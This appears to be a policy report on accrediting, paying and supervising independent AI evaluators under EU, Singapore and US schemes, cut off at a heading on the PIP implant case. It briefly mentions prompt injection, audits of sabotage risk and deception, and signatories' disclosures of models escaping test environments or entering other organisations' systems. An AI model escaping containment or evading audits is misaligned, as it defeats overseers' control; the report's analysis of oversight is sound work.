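In July 2026 the European Union amended the Act before most of its rules for high-risk systems had taken effect. The requirements for the listed high-risk uses, including biometrics, had been due on 2 August 2026 and now apply from 2 December 2027. Those for AI in regulated products apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) attributes the postponement to delays in preparing standards and setting up national authorities.

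The amendment also makes it easier for established certifiers to move into AI. Many bodies are already designated under product laws, for example to certify medical devices. Where the product law allows it, a body can now make a single application and go through one assessment for both that law and the AI Act, and a body designated under several product laws has to apply only once. Even where the single procedure isn't available, an applicant can reuse documents from its earlier designations.

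In the meantime, these bodies can assess the AI in products they already certify, as long as their existing designation included a check of their independence and competence. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. It is unclear whether a body that applies in time can keep assessing AI while it waits for a decision. The article sets only the application deadline, while the preamble describes a power that lasts for 18 months from 27 July 2026. If the power ends after 18 months, it would expire about six months before the product rules begin, and a slow authority could leave a competent body unable to assess AI just as developers needed it.

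A new list of codes defines what each notified body may assess. One set of codes covers the product or biometric use, and another covers the technology, such as systems that process images and video. The list follows the principle that accreditation should have a scope, but a single code covers all generative AI systems, and another covers "emerging" technologies, including AI agents. The Spanish laboratory's eight-page list of test methods for electronic components was far more precise. A notified body could qualify for the generative AI code based on its work on one kind of system and then assess a very different kind.

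Some systems will go unassessed for years. If a developer lawfully put at least one unit of a system on the market before the rules apply, it can keep selling that type and model without a certificate until it significantly changes the design. This gives developers a reason to launch early, but many may soon lose the exemption because they change their AI products so often.

The amendment creates an unusual arrangement in which the developer pays for an evaluation but the Commission chooses who does it. The Commission's AI Office now supervises AI systems whose developer also built the underlying general-purpose model, as well as those that form part of very large online platforms or search engines. If such a system is high-risk and needs outside assessment, the Commission is responsible for the assessment and must assign it to a notified body, which the developer pays directly. The Commission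 can take the work away immediately if the body does it badly. Few systems are likely to qualify, since most high-risk uses need no notified body and many products remain under national supervision.

### How many notified bodies exist

Certifiers have begun to obtain accreditation for biometric AI. BSI (2026) announced in March that the Dutch accreditation body had granted it temporary accreditation. DEKRA's *Standards for Trustworthy and Compliant AI* describes the German-based testing company as the first laboratory accredited under the AI Act, also by the Dutch body. Biometric Update's *DEKRA to conduct conformity assessment on high risk biometric systems* called DEKRA officially authorised to conduct assessments, but accreditation alone does not give it that authority. A member state must also designate the company.

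Team-NB, the association of notified bodies for medical devices, warned in May 2026 that designation can begin only after the EU and national governments have adopted implementing rules, perhaps in early 2027. On that timetable, there would still be no bodies designated under the AI Act in December 2026. Authorities would then have less than two years to designate notified bodies, which would have to assess medical devices with AI in the time left.

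Team-NB's members would benefit from an easier route to designation, so they have an interest in issuing such warnings, but other evidence supports them. By 17 June 2026, nine member states had named both the notifying and the market surveillance authorities that the Act requires, according to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that tracks the Act. The position was partly clear in twelve others, and six had named neither, so evaluators in those six had no authority to apply to.

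Taylor (2025) reported in *Euro Roundup* that Team-NB had already warned of a shortage in October 2025. The amendment has since dealt with some of Team-NB's concerns. It adopted the scope codes, which authorities will use to designate notified bodies for both products and biometrics, and it temporarily lets existing bodies assess the AI in products. This permission should help medical device makers but not biometrics developers, who need a body designated under the AI Act itself and whose rules start eight months earlier.

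A shortage of evaluators can cause wrongful refusals, because developers of safe systems may have to wait, as makers of medical devices already do. It can also cause wrongful approvals if authorities under pressure to clear the backlog accredit evaluators they would otherwise have rejected.

The number of systems that need assessment may also fall. EU lawmakers are revising the medical device rules, and TÜV-Verband's *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) warned in September of a "Sektor-Exit" that would take medical devices out of the AI Act. In December, TÜV-Verband said exemptions from the Act and fewer independent tests could create new risks for patients. The association represents German testing companies, which would lose business, but patients would also lose a check that the EU enacted only two years ago.

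### General-purpose models follow a separate route

The Commission directly supervises general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and notified bodies do not certify them. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

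Article 92 of the Act allows the Commission to appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, and to demand access to the model, including its source code. Some of these experts may come from the scientific panel, whose members the Commission selects for their technical knowledge and independence from AI developers. The panel can also send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, and the alert can lead to an evaluation. The 2026 amendment gave the AI Office a similar power to appoint outside experts and auditors when it supervises AI systems.

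These experts need no accreditation or designation. The Commission judges their competence itself, which gives it more discretion than a notifying authority has, but the developer cannot choose a lenient evaluator. Given the size of the unit, the arrangement is better suited to investigating a suspected problem than to checking every new model.

Routine outside testing depends on the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary document from 2025 that explains how developers can comply with the Act. Developers of the most capable models who sign its safety chapter agree to use independent external evaluators in addition to their own testing. They can skip external evaluation if the model is similar to, or safer than, one already shown to be acceptable, or if they searched for a qualified evaluator and found none. Under the Code, evaluators should have expertise in the relevant risk,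 technical skill and good information security. No authority checks these qualifications in advance, so the developer decides who is qualified, much as in Illinois.

The Code also gives developers less legal certainty than a harmonised standard would. According to the amendment's preamble, codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and create no presumption that a developer has complied. The EU's system of accreditation and designation is therefore most developed for products and biometrics and largely absent for the frontier models that concern lawmakers in California and Illinois.

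### Singapore accredits testing firms

Singapore has started with the generative AI applications that businesses buy and use. Its AI Tester Accreditation Programme is for firms that test them as a service. The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), runs the programme. Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development, said it was meant to set standards and maintain confidence in the testers themselves, according to GovInsider's *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms* (2026).

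The programme grew out of a trial that began in February 2025 and tested 30 applications from 14 sectors. It covered AI agents and risks such as prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in the material an AI system reads. The trial gave Singapore some practical experience with testers' work before it decided how to judge them, although 30 applications is a small basis for a national scheme.

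AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* lists one technical criterion and four about the company. To assess the first, the foundation checks the specific testing services a firm claims to offer against guidelines such as IMDA's starter kit for testing applications built on language models. The firm must also have a relevant track record and a commitment to do business in Singapore, sound finances, the staff and capacity for the work, and a declared line of business that matches what it can do.

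None of the five criteria concerns conflicts of interest. A firm could apparently qualify while depending on one large client, or while advising the companies it tests. The commitment to Singapore could also exclude a competent foreign firm for reasons unrelated to its testing.

The foundation states unusually clearly that accreditation does not guarantee that an application is safe. An accredited firm's test covers an agreed set of risks at one moment. It does not cover later updates, newly emerging risks or problems that arise when the buyer connects the application to other systems. The buyer remains responsible for deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If customers read it, a notice like this could prevent the misunderstanding that followed NASK's announcement in Poland.

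Accreditation is free, so small testing firms can afford to apply and the foundation earns no fees by accrediting weak firms. Because accreditation lasts 12 months, the foundation can revise its criteria each year as test methods change. This is harder for the EU, whose standards take years to write. But the foundation also wants to build a local testing industry and plans to introduce accredited firms to potential customers, which may make it awkward to remove one.

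Singaporean law does not require an application to pass an accredited test before it is sold, so a tester there has much less power than a European notified body. A mistaken refusal might lose a developer a customer, but it would not keep the application off the market. The programme was due to open in the third quarter of 2026. In July the foundation had not yet accredited any firm and was still consulting companies about the programme's scope and collecting expressions of interest.

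## Proposals to assign evaluators and inspect their work

An evaluator approved as capable of good work may still do poor work on a particular AI system, and in most of the American and European schemes the developer chooses its own evaluator. Some researchers therefore want a separate body to inspect finished evaluations, choose the evaluator for the developer, or do both.

Proponents of these proposals mainly worry that developers will choose lenient evaluators, as banks chose lenient credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banning fees that depend on the result does not remove the pressure on evaluators to be lenient, and Brundage and colleagues note that an evaluator could also lose access to future models after a harsh report. Small evaluators can least afford to lose a client, and Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* warns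 that many of them could become financially dependent on the companies they assess.

### A fund between the developer and the evaluator

Kalkar and colleagues would make developers pay for evaluations without letting them choose who does the work. Their plan needs four new bodies or roles:

- An oversight body designates evaluators for particular kinds of work and inspects the results. It never evaluates AI systems itself. It could be a government agency or a non-profit like ABET, which accredits American engineering degrees.
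- A fund administrator collects the fees, assigns an evaluator to each job and pays it. It operates under the oversight body but has separate governance, in which developers and evaluators have no part.
- An arbitration authority makes binding decisions when a company refuses to hand over information.
- A "skilled IVO panel", made up of one or more other designated evaluators, reviews contested findings.

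A law would require companies to pay in advance, on a sliding scale based on how complex the evaluation is. The administrator could spend the money only on the evaluation system. A publicly accountable body would approve the budget and fees, and the fund would publish an independent audit of its accounts every year. Part of the money would go into a reserve for retests, incidents and panel reviews, and neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto that work.

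The closest model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of American public companies. Companies and brokers pay for it through a compulsory fee. American drug companies have also paid fees since 1992 towards the government's review of their products. Both fees pay for the regulators' own work, whereas the AI fund would also hire private evaluators. Its administrator would therefore have to run a fair market as well as collect money.

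### One evaluation from fee to public statement

Suppose a company sells schools a maths tutor built on another developer's frontier model. Lawmakers require an independent evaluation of AI tutors for children, so the company pays its fee into the fund.

The administrator invites bids from evaluators designated for education. Each bidder submits a plan that sets out the question, the version of the tutor, the pupils affected, the methods and the evidence it will need. An allocation committee rejects technically weak plans and compares prices only among the rest. It also considers how the bidders' earlier work did in inspections. The tutor company can object to the winner if it documents a conflict of interest or a missing qualification, but it can't ask for a more sympathetic evaluator.

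The evaluator then asks the developer of the underlying model for safety test records. The developer cites trade secrets and offers a summary instead, and the arbitration authority decides whether the summary is enough. If important records never arrive, the evaluator can report insufficient evidence, so nobody can pass by withholding information. That could hurt the tutor company even if it has done nothing wrong. Kalkar and colleagues therefore propose that the law require model developers to share information with evaluators of products built on their models.

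Testing shows that the tutor often accepts a wrong answer if a pupil insists on it. The company fixes one version of the problem and disputes the rest. The evaluator retests the fix and checks whether it caused new faults. A panel that took no part in the original work gives its opinion on the disputed finding, and anything still unresolved stays on the record.

The fund pays the evaluator for reaching agreed milestones, such as finishing data collection and delivering the final report. The evaluator earns nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more failures. An evaluator paid for each failure it found would have a reason to exaggerate wrongful refusals.

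The oversight body receives the full report. The tutor company and the model developer each see the findings about their own product, without the other's trade secrets. The public gets a statement of what the evaluator tested, the overall result and its limits. Schools, insurers, regulators and courts can use the result as evidence, but they decide for themselves what to do about it.

The oversight body may later inspect the evaluation. It would pick some cases at random and add those with high stakes or credible complaints. An evaluator whose conclusions lacked support would have to redo the analysis or run more tests at its own expense. An evaluator with serious or repeated failures would get no new assignments and could lose its designation.

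This proposal is the most complete, but it could be slow. Kalkar and colleagues set no time limits for bidding, arbitration or panel reviews, even though they note that leading developers release a new model about every two months. All four authors belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, and evaluation organisations would gain from a compulsory fund.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues focus less on who hires the evaluator than on how far anyone can rely on its conclusions. The lead author, Miles Brundage, used to work on policy at OpenAI and in January 2026, the month the paper came out, launched a non-profit to promote outside audits, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026).

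The paper calls its evaluators auditors and defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Each level describes how confident the auditor is in its conclusion, so an auditor could report with high assurance that a developer's safeguards are terrible.

| Level | Time and access | Example of a conclusion | What the auditor could still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; tests of one system and a little internal information | Three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks | Abilities that are hard to draw out; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
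| AAL-2, moderate | Months; extensive documents, staff interviews and partial access to the workings of key systems | The auditor reproduced the developer's own tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models and continuous monitoring | The developer has carried out no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring equipment; collusion among several parties | Several million dollars a year |
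| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records and unannounced inspections by several teams | The developer kept to agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Entirely new ways of evading checks | Several million dollars a year |

The cost estimates are very uncertain. The paper recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. According to the paper, one of the first AAL-1 audits was a review by METR, a non-profit evaluator, of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. In January 2026 the authors thought that AAL-3 might become feasible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, but only with heavy investment.

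Stating the level would make it harder for a developer to present a three-week test as proof that the whole company is safe. It would also show how little the cheaper audits can reveal about dishonesty. At AAL-1 the auditor takes the developer's statements largely at face value, and at AAL-2 it still assumes that nobody is actively deceiving it.

### Independence and an auditor of auditors

Brundage and colleagues propose several safeguards for independence:

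- Lead auditors may not directly own shares in the developer, and everyone else on the audit must disclose any they own.
- Auditing firms keep audits strictly separate from consulting and avoid relying on one client for much of their income.
- Staff observe a cooling-off period when they move between developers and auditors, in either direction.
- Standard contract terms make it harder for developers to shop for a favourable auditor.

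The rule about income may be hard to comply with. Financial auditors often treat a client as a threat to their independence once it provides 10% or 15% of their annual fees. An AI auditor could easily exceed either figure because there are so few frontier developers, and the paper suggests that the threshold may need to be higher.

The authors list several alternatives to the developer-pays model without recommending one: payment by insurers, a fund run by a regulator, industry levies and payments from business customers. They wanted progress on alternatives by the end of 2026. They think payment by insurers or regulators merits particular attention, because an insurer wants an accurate estimate of risk. But an insurer may lose a customer if it overestimates a risk and may have to pay for a disaster if it underestimates one, so its auditors could lean towards wrongful refusals. The more thorough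 audits urgently need another source of funding, since AAL-3 already requires someone other than the developer to pay.

The paper is more definite about inspection, recommending that policymakers set up a non-profit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. This body would write standards, subject to final government approval, and could accredit auditors, inspect their work, fine them and revoke their accreditation. As a non-profit, it could pay more than the government does, which would help it compete with AI companies for staff. The value of copying the PCAOB depends on whether its inspections have improved financial audits.

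Under one inspection method in the paper, a second auditor would repeat an audit with the same access, and the overseer would compare the conclusions. The first auditor's files can show whether it followed its procedure, but a repeat audit is more likely to show whether it passed a bad system or failed a good one. Repeat audits would be expensive, so the overseer could probably afford only a small sample.

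### Where the two designs differ

Kalkar and colleagues would have a committee select the evaluator. Brundage and colleagues would let developers keep hiring auditors for now, under standard terms and the overseer's supervision. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, is closer to the committee plan. It calls for a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors and assign them to audits.

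The two papers also disagree about what to evaluate. Kalkar and colleagues tie each finding to a single use of a single system, whereas Brundage and colleagues consider the whole company the most important thing to audit. An audit that found a developer's flagship chatbot well controlled would miss a more dangerous model running inside the company. Both concerns are reasonable, because a school needs to know about its AI tutor, while a government worried about stolen or uncontrolled models needs to know about the company.

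The proposals also differ somewhat in the harms and companies they cover. Brundage and colleagues include deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots. They leave out slow changes to society, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI, and companies that only use other developers' models. Kalkar and colleagues want evaluations to include those companies and to cover reliability, accessibility, effects on work, and who gains or loses from a system.

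Even an independent evaluator can have little effect if its remit is too narrow. A 2021 New York City law requires audits of AI hiring tools, but the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* says the law's scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

Brundage and colleagues propose that when a developer withholds evidence without good reason, the auditor should draw conclusions against the developer, with arbitration if the two disagree. Kalkar and colleagues propose a milder finding of "insufficient evidence." This is less likely to condemn a safe system whose developer is merely secretive, but a customer who wants a clear answer may still treat it as a failure.

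### Objections to a central assigner

A single allocation committee would be an attractive target for capture, because whoever controlled it could influence every evaluation, while a developer that hires its own evaluator can influence only that evaluator. Industry, politicians and other groups might all try to control the committee. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that includes many people worried about AI catastrophes. Kalkar and colleagues also cite a warning that evaluators and developers' staff often share social circles and ideas about risk, which could create an ideological "monoculture".

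To avoid concentrating power, the proposals divide it up. Lawmakers would decide which risks need evaluation, other bodies would write the standards, and committee members would serve fixed terms and recuse themselves when they have a conflict of interest. Brundage and colleagues would let several governments appoint and remove members of their overseer's board. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, is a precedent for keeping funders at a distance. The US government and vehicle makers jointly fund it, but its research and review committees work independently of both.

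These measures should help with financial pressure, but Kalkar and colleagues admit that political and ideological conflicts are harder to identify and contain. A developer wrongly refused in the EU can also try another notified body, whereas under the fund it must rely on a review panel chosen by the same administrator that assigns evaluators. A separate body should choose the panel.

Another objection is that the committee may assign an evaluator with the wrong expertise. Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time at organisations dedicated to evaluating frontier AI safety, and many of these organisations specialise. Apollo Research, for example, mainly tests for deception, while SecureBio assesses biological risks. An evaluator working outside its field could miss a real danger or mistake a harmless result for a dangerous one.

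Kalkar and colleagues answer this well by limiting designation to certain kinds of work, requiring bidders to explain their methods, and letting several organisations bid together with one of them accountable. But the committee needs enough expertise to judge the bids, and some fields may have only one or two qualified evaluators. Rotating evaluators to avoid favouritism would also conflict with AAL-3, which requires a lead auditor to stay for several years.

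Finally, compulsory fees need legislation, and lawmakers have so far chosen a different approach. The Institute for Law and AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* explains that California and Illinois left developers to hire their own evaluators, and that the FRONTIER Act would have the largest developers retain licensed IVOs. The Federation of American Scientists proposal makes its industry fee opt-in. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) suggests a levy on participating AI laboratories and investors to fund a narrower body, which would judge claims about who controls AI organisations rather than evaluate models. The body would dissolve if nobody had joined after two years.

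Voluntary funding is easier to start, but a developer that dislikes its assigned evaluator can stop paying. Kalkar and colleagues see the same weakness in Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts. Meta put an initial $130 million into an irrevocable trust for the board, but the board still relies on the company for further money. Until a law requires fees, Brundage and colleagues propose requiring audits in government purchasing rules. A government buyer could also insist on choosing the evaluator. This would test assignment on a small scale without a levy.

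## The case against relying on accredited private evaluators

The laws and proposals described so far differ on who should approve, pay and supervise private evaluators, but they all rest on the assumption that governments can rely on them. Two camps reject that assumption. Business groups argue that AI evaluation is too immature for formal approval, so developers should arrange their own assessments for now. The other camp thinks the risks are too serious to leave to private firms and wants the state to test the most capable models itself.

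### The argument that approval is premature

At a California Senate committee hearing in July 2025, a witness for the California Chamber of Commerce called AB 1405, the bill that created the state's registry of AI auditors, "premature". The witness said that without objective standards for judging auditors, a registry would encourage audits of doubtful quality and that it "will breed distrust", according to Citizen Portal's *Committee advances bill to register third‑party AI auditors after split testimony* (2025), an AI-written summary of the hearing. The Senate Appropriations Committee's analysis records the same argument from a coalition that included the Chamber. The coalition warned that poor audits could damage trust in both auditing and AI.

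A customer who finds an auditor on a state website may assume that officials have checked its work. If a few registered auditors produce worthless reports, customers can't tell which of the others are any good, and careful auditors lose business along with careless ones. The disclaimer and the removal powers in the final law are useful, but neither helps customers identify competent auditors.

In a letter against SB 813, the Chamber and three technology associations called the AI auditing industry "virtually non-existent". They wanted auditors to have professional certification, a duty of confidentiality, clear standards and legal consequences for misconduct. Legislative staff quoted the letter in the Assembly privacy committee's analysis of the bill and concluded that the main obstacle was the lack of rules on who may audit and how to hold auditors accountable. Accreditation is supposed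 to supply such rules, so the letter is a better argument for strengthening the registry than for abandoning it.

The Chamber nevertheless opposed the commission that SB 813 would have set up to write standards. It argued that established standards organisations write better standards because they bring together thousands of experts over many years. The two positions are consistent, but together they would postpone formal approval for a long time. The EU relied on standards organisations and had to delay its rules for high-risk systems, partly because the standards were late.

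The argument is stronger against compulsory audits. In its *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026), the trade association NetChoice told legislators that the bill would make companies hire "non-existent auditors to perform undefined audits against non-existent standards" or risk penalties of up to $3 million. It also objected to the phrase "unreasonable catastrophic risk" because the bill did not specify whether a 0.1% chance of catastrophe would be reasonable. NetChoice asked legislators to remove the audit requirement or first commission a study of whether qualified evaluators and standards could exist in time.

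Malackowski and Malackowski (2026), who support the Illinois law, concede in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that it describes "a profession that does not exist". Accounting firms can audit a company against a set of controls, but they have not yet combined those methods with expertise in frontier models. Specialist AI evaluators have the expertise, but they test models rather than audit compliance, and many have research relationships with the developers they would examine.

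Malackowski and Malackowski do not consider this a flaw in the law. They compare the law to the American securities laws of 1933 and 1934, which built up the auditing profession, and to Underwriters Laboratories, which an insurance investigator founded in 1894 to test electrical products. They also co-founded an AI assurance company, so they would benefit if the profession grew. The history they cite partly supports the other side, though. In the pattern they describe, a profession forms after somebody finds a way to measure a new technology, but Illinois has ordered the audits before there is an agreed way to measure the safety of frontier models.

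*Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, has a better answer to NetChoice. The centre considers the required audit modest because it mainly checks a developer against its own framework, and it expects the 2028 deadline to encourage people to develop the missing methods. NetChoice's study could have taken place in the 18 months between the law's signing and the start of the audits.

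However, the centre adds that some developers' frameworks are too vague to audit. For example, a company cannot break a promise that it "may also solicit external expert input". The centre wants developers to make more concrete promises and suggests that Illinois publish guidance on what an adequate audit involves. It also reports that New York's legislature passed an audit requirement, then dropped it after long negotiations in which the industry had a lot of influence. If legislators postpone an audit requirement because they consider it premature, they may never revive it.

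### How early approval could lock in weak methods

An accreditation body needs something definite to check, often a written test method. Once the body approves a method, evaluators train their staff to use it, customers cite it in contracts, and courts may come to regard it as accepted good practice. If researchers later discover that the method measures the wrong thing, many people will still have a reason to keep using it.

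An accredited AI evaluation could easily measure the wrong thing. Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) warns that a test of knowledge about pathogens may measure general microbiology rather than the ability to make a weapon. A hacking exercise may likewise measure skill at puzzles. A laboratory accredited to run such a biology test might fail a harmless model that had memorised textbooks and pass a dangerous one that was poor at recalling facts but good at correcting mistakes in experiments. Accreditation would make both errors look more authoritative.

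The danger depends on how a government designs its scheme. Singapore's accreditation lasts only a year, California will let evaluators propose their own methods, and ISO's flexible scope lets an approved evaluator change methods within its field. Each of these provisions makes it easier to abandon a bad test.

Early approval could also favour established companies. The first evaluators to qualify may influence the criteria that later applicants with different methods would have to meet. NetChoice argues similarly that large developers can absorb the cost of compliance more easily than start-ups. This objection is weak against the Illinois audits, which apply only to large developers, but stronger against voluntary schemes like California's, where a small developer could lose customers to a rival that can afford an evaluation.

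Ohio has considered its own IVO bill, and TechNet argues that a developer selling across the country could face several incompatible sets of "best practices" if states adopt separate schemes. That is a good reason to prefer a national scheme, or for states to recognise each other's evaluators, but it does not show that approving evaluators is a mistake.

### Assessments that developers arrange

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023. The forum prefers outside assessments that are "fit-for-purpose", meaning that the developer decides when to bring in outsiders and how thorough they should be. The decision depends on the model, its intended use, the assessor's qualifications and the level of risk. The forum describes three uses for outside assessors:

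- They can check the developer's own work by repeating its tests, reviewing its methods or examining the reasoning behind its conclusions.
- They can test the model with methods of their own, including attempts to break its safeguards.
- They can lend the developer's internal team specialist knowledge or extra staff.

For example, if a model is far from any dangerous threshold, an outside review of the developer's tests may be enough. If a model might soon help someone make a biological weapon, the developer might also ask biologists to test it using their own methods. The best argument for the forum's approach is that a law requiring the same audit of both models would waste the time of the few experts available.

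A developer usually learns from its own tests how close its model is to a threshold, so a developer that underestimates its model is likely to order too light an assessment. The forum also advises developers to give assessors only the minimum information they need, and an assessor may not know what is missing. Outsiders who only lend staff to the internal team do not provide an independent evaluation, although a company could still advertise their involvement.

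The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that the lack of technical standards makes assessments hard to compare, and lists accreditation of assessors among the things the field still needs. It therefore disagrees with supporters of accreditation mostly about timing and about how much developers should decide in the meantime.

### The White House accord

Opponents of formal approval can now point to a voluntary alternative, the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceX and Nvidia signed it on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. Several signatories had recently disclosed that their models had got out of test environments or into other organisations' systems.

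*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of protection. A company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, and an internal team checks that this monitoring works. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" then assesses the controls, and an independent committee of the board receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems. Trump called the accord morally binding, and the signatories agreed that it may eventually make sense to turn these measures into law.

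The accord originally had no dates. On 3 December the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists:

| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| End of 2026 | Set up its own model safety team, engage an outside auditor, and publish a plan and timetable for technical controls |
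| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for the controls, and try to have independent directors meet to check whether it is keeping to the accord |

This is much faster than legislation, since the companies have promised to hire auditors a year before Illinois's first audits begin. The promise also weakens the claim that no auditors exist, because six of the world's largest AI companies evidently expect to find some within weeks.

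The accord does not define who qualifies as an auditor. The reported terms require independence but no accreditation, relevant experience or government approval, so each company can apply its own definition. The auditor's job is also unclear. The September text calls for an assessment of whether the company's controls work, which an accounting firm might be able to do. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes a December White House statement that refers to an auditor hired "to monitor model safety", which could require continuous technical testing.

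Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore keep its promise by hiring an inexperienced firm on 31 December and asking it to report in 2028. The auditors may also have little to check at first, because the minimum standards are due a month after the deadline for hiring them. The accord is "nonbinding", according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). Faisal points out in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (2026) that a company faces no penalty for missing a date.

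### The argument that the state should do the testing

Supporters of direct government testing point out that private evaluators depend on developers for income and cannot see most of what governments know about terrorists and foreign hackers. The main government testers are Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

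Government testers can recruit experts and obtain early access to models, as the British institute has done. It began building its team in November 2023 and about a year later described it as one of the largest safety evaluation teams in the world. By then it had tested several models before release and begun to arrange joint tests with its American counterpart.

The biggest advantage of state evaluators is access to secret information. To judge whether a model would help someone build a weapon, an evaluator has to know how people try to build one and what currently stops them. AI Security Institute staff wrote that this often requires highly sensitive information about threats, which state evaluators are well placed to use. A private firm can employ people with security clearances, but the government still decides what they may see. Even the Frontier Model Forum considers outside testing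 especially helpful in classified areas, where developers may lack the necessary data.

The Trump administration has moved some way in this direction. A June 2026 executive order created a voluntary framework under which developers give the government early access to their most advanced models, with the National Security Agency in a central role, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google called the order an important step.

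Some prominent advocates of a stronger government role still want private evaluators. In a June 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the US should regulate frontier AI much as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft, with the power to block or reverse a release. But he would have "a qualified third party" do the testing, according to the Assembly committee's analysis. A framework that Anthropic published with the essay suggests that governments explore licensing evaluators and help fund them.

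Representatives Obernolte and Trahan's draft Great American AI Act would go further by having the federal centre evaluate models itself, as well as license IVOs, review their findings and refer cases to the Attorney General. Evaluating models would give the centre the expertise to recognise a careless IVO, and it could compare the IVO's results with its own. But the centre might favour its own methods when deciding which evaluators to license. The EU tries to avoid a similar conflict by forbidding its notifying authorities to compete with the bodies they supervise.

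The first difficulty with direct government testing is capacity. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of AB 1405 cited the state government's "limited resources and expertise" as a reason to use independent auditors. An early version of that bill's registry would have cost an estimated $5 million to $10 million a year, even though its staff would not have done any testing.

Even a large institute has to choose what to test. In its first year, the AI Security Institute concentrated on models likely to match or surpass the best existing ones, and it acknowledged that it could miss other dangerous systems. It planned to run quick automated tests first and more thorough ones only if the results were worrying, but it did not yet know how often the quick tests would miss something the longer ones would find. A government tester can therefore wrongly approve systems too, and an institute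 of this kind could hardly check every AI tutor and hiring tool.

Political pressure is another risk. The Associated Press reported in November 2026 that the White House had asked officials at CAISSI, an independent division of the Commerce Department, to report informally to a White House office (PBS News, *AP sources*, 2026). A president could want a favoured company's model to pass or a critic's model to fail, and an informal reporting line makes such pressure hard for outsiders to detect, though the report does not prove that anyone has interfered with a test. A law that protected the centre's director from dismissal and required the centre to publish its methods would reduce the risk.

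Finally, government testers may lack the legal power to require access. The British institute has tested models by agreement with their developers. The American order requests access but doesn't require it, although the administration has used other powers to intervene in releases. A developer that expects a bad result might decline to take part. The EU's AI Office can demand access, but it has few staff to use it.

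These limits suggest that governments should test for dangers where secret information matters most, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, and leave most other evaluations to private firms. The AI Security Institute similarly looks for areas where government has special expertise and tries not to duplicate what others already do.

### The factual disagreements

Much of the argument between these camps and the supporters of accreditation depends on questions of fact:

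- Are there enough competent evaluators? NetChoice says that companies have nobody to hire. The auditors that the six companies choose by 31 December will provide some evidence, if the companies name them.
- Do standards have to exist before governments require evaluations, or does a requirement encourage people to write them? Illinois's first audits will help to answer this.
- Can accreditation bodies revise their criteria as quickly as test methods change?
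- Are evaluators more lenient when the developer chooses and pays them? If not, the forum's approach is much safer than its critics believe.
- How much does secret information change the result of a test? If private and government evaluators usually reached the same conclusion about the same model, the case for state testing would be weaker.
- Can governments protect their testers from political pressure and pay enough to keep them from leaving for AI companies?
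- Will developers keep voluntary promises when an evaluator's findings would delay a profitable model?

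## The PIP breast implant case

Older industries offer evidence on some of these disagreements. In Europe, notified bodies have certified medical devices since the 1990s, under rules that resemble those of the AI Act. Their best-known failure involved Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company that filled many of its breast implants with undeclared industrial silicone for more than seven years. During that time TÜV Rheinland, a large German certifier, repeatedly renewed PIP's certificates.

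### What TÜV Rheinland agreed to check

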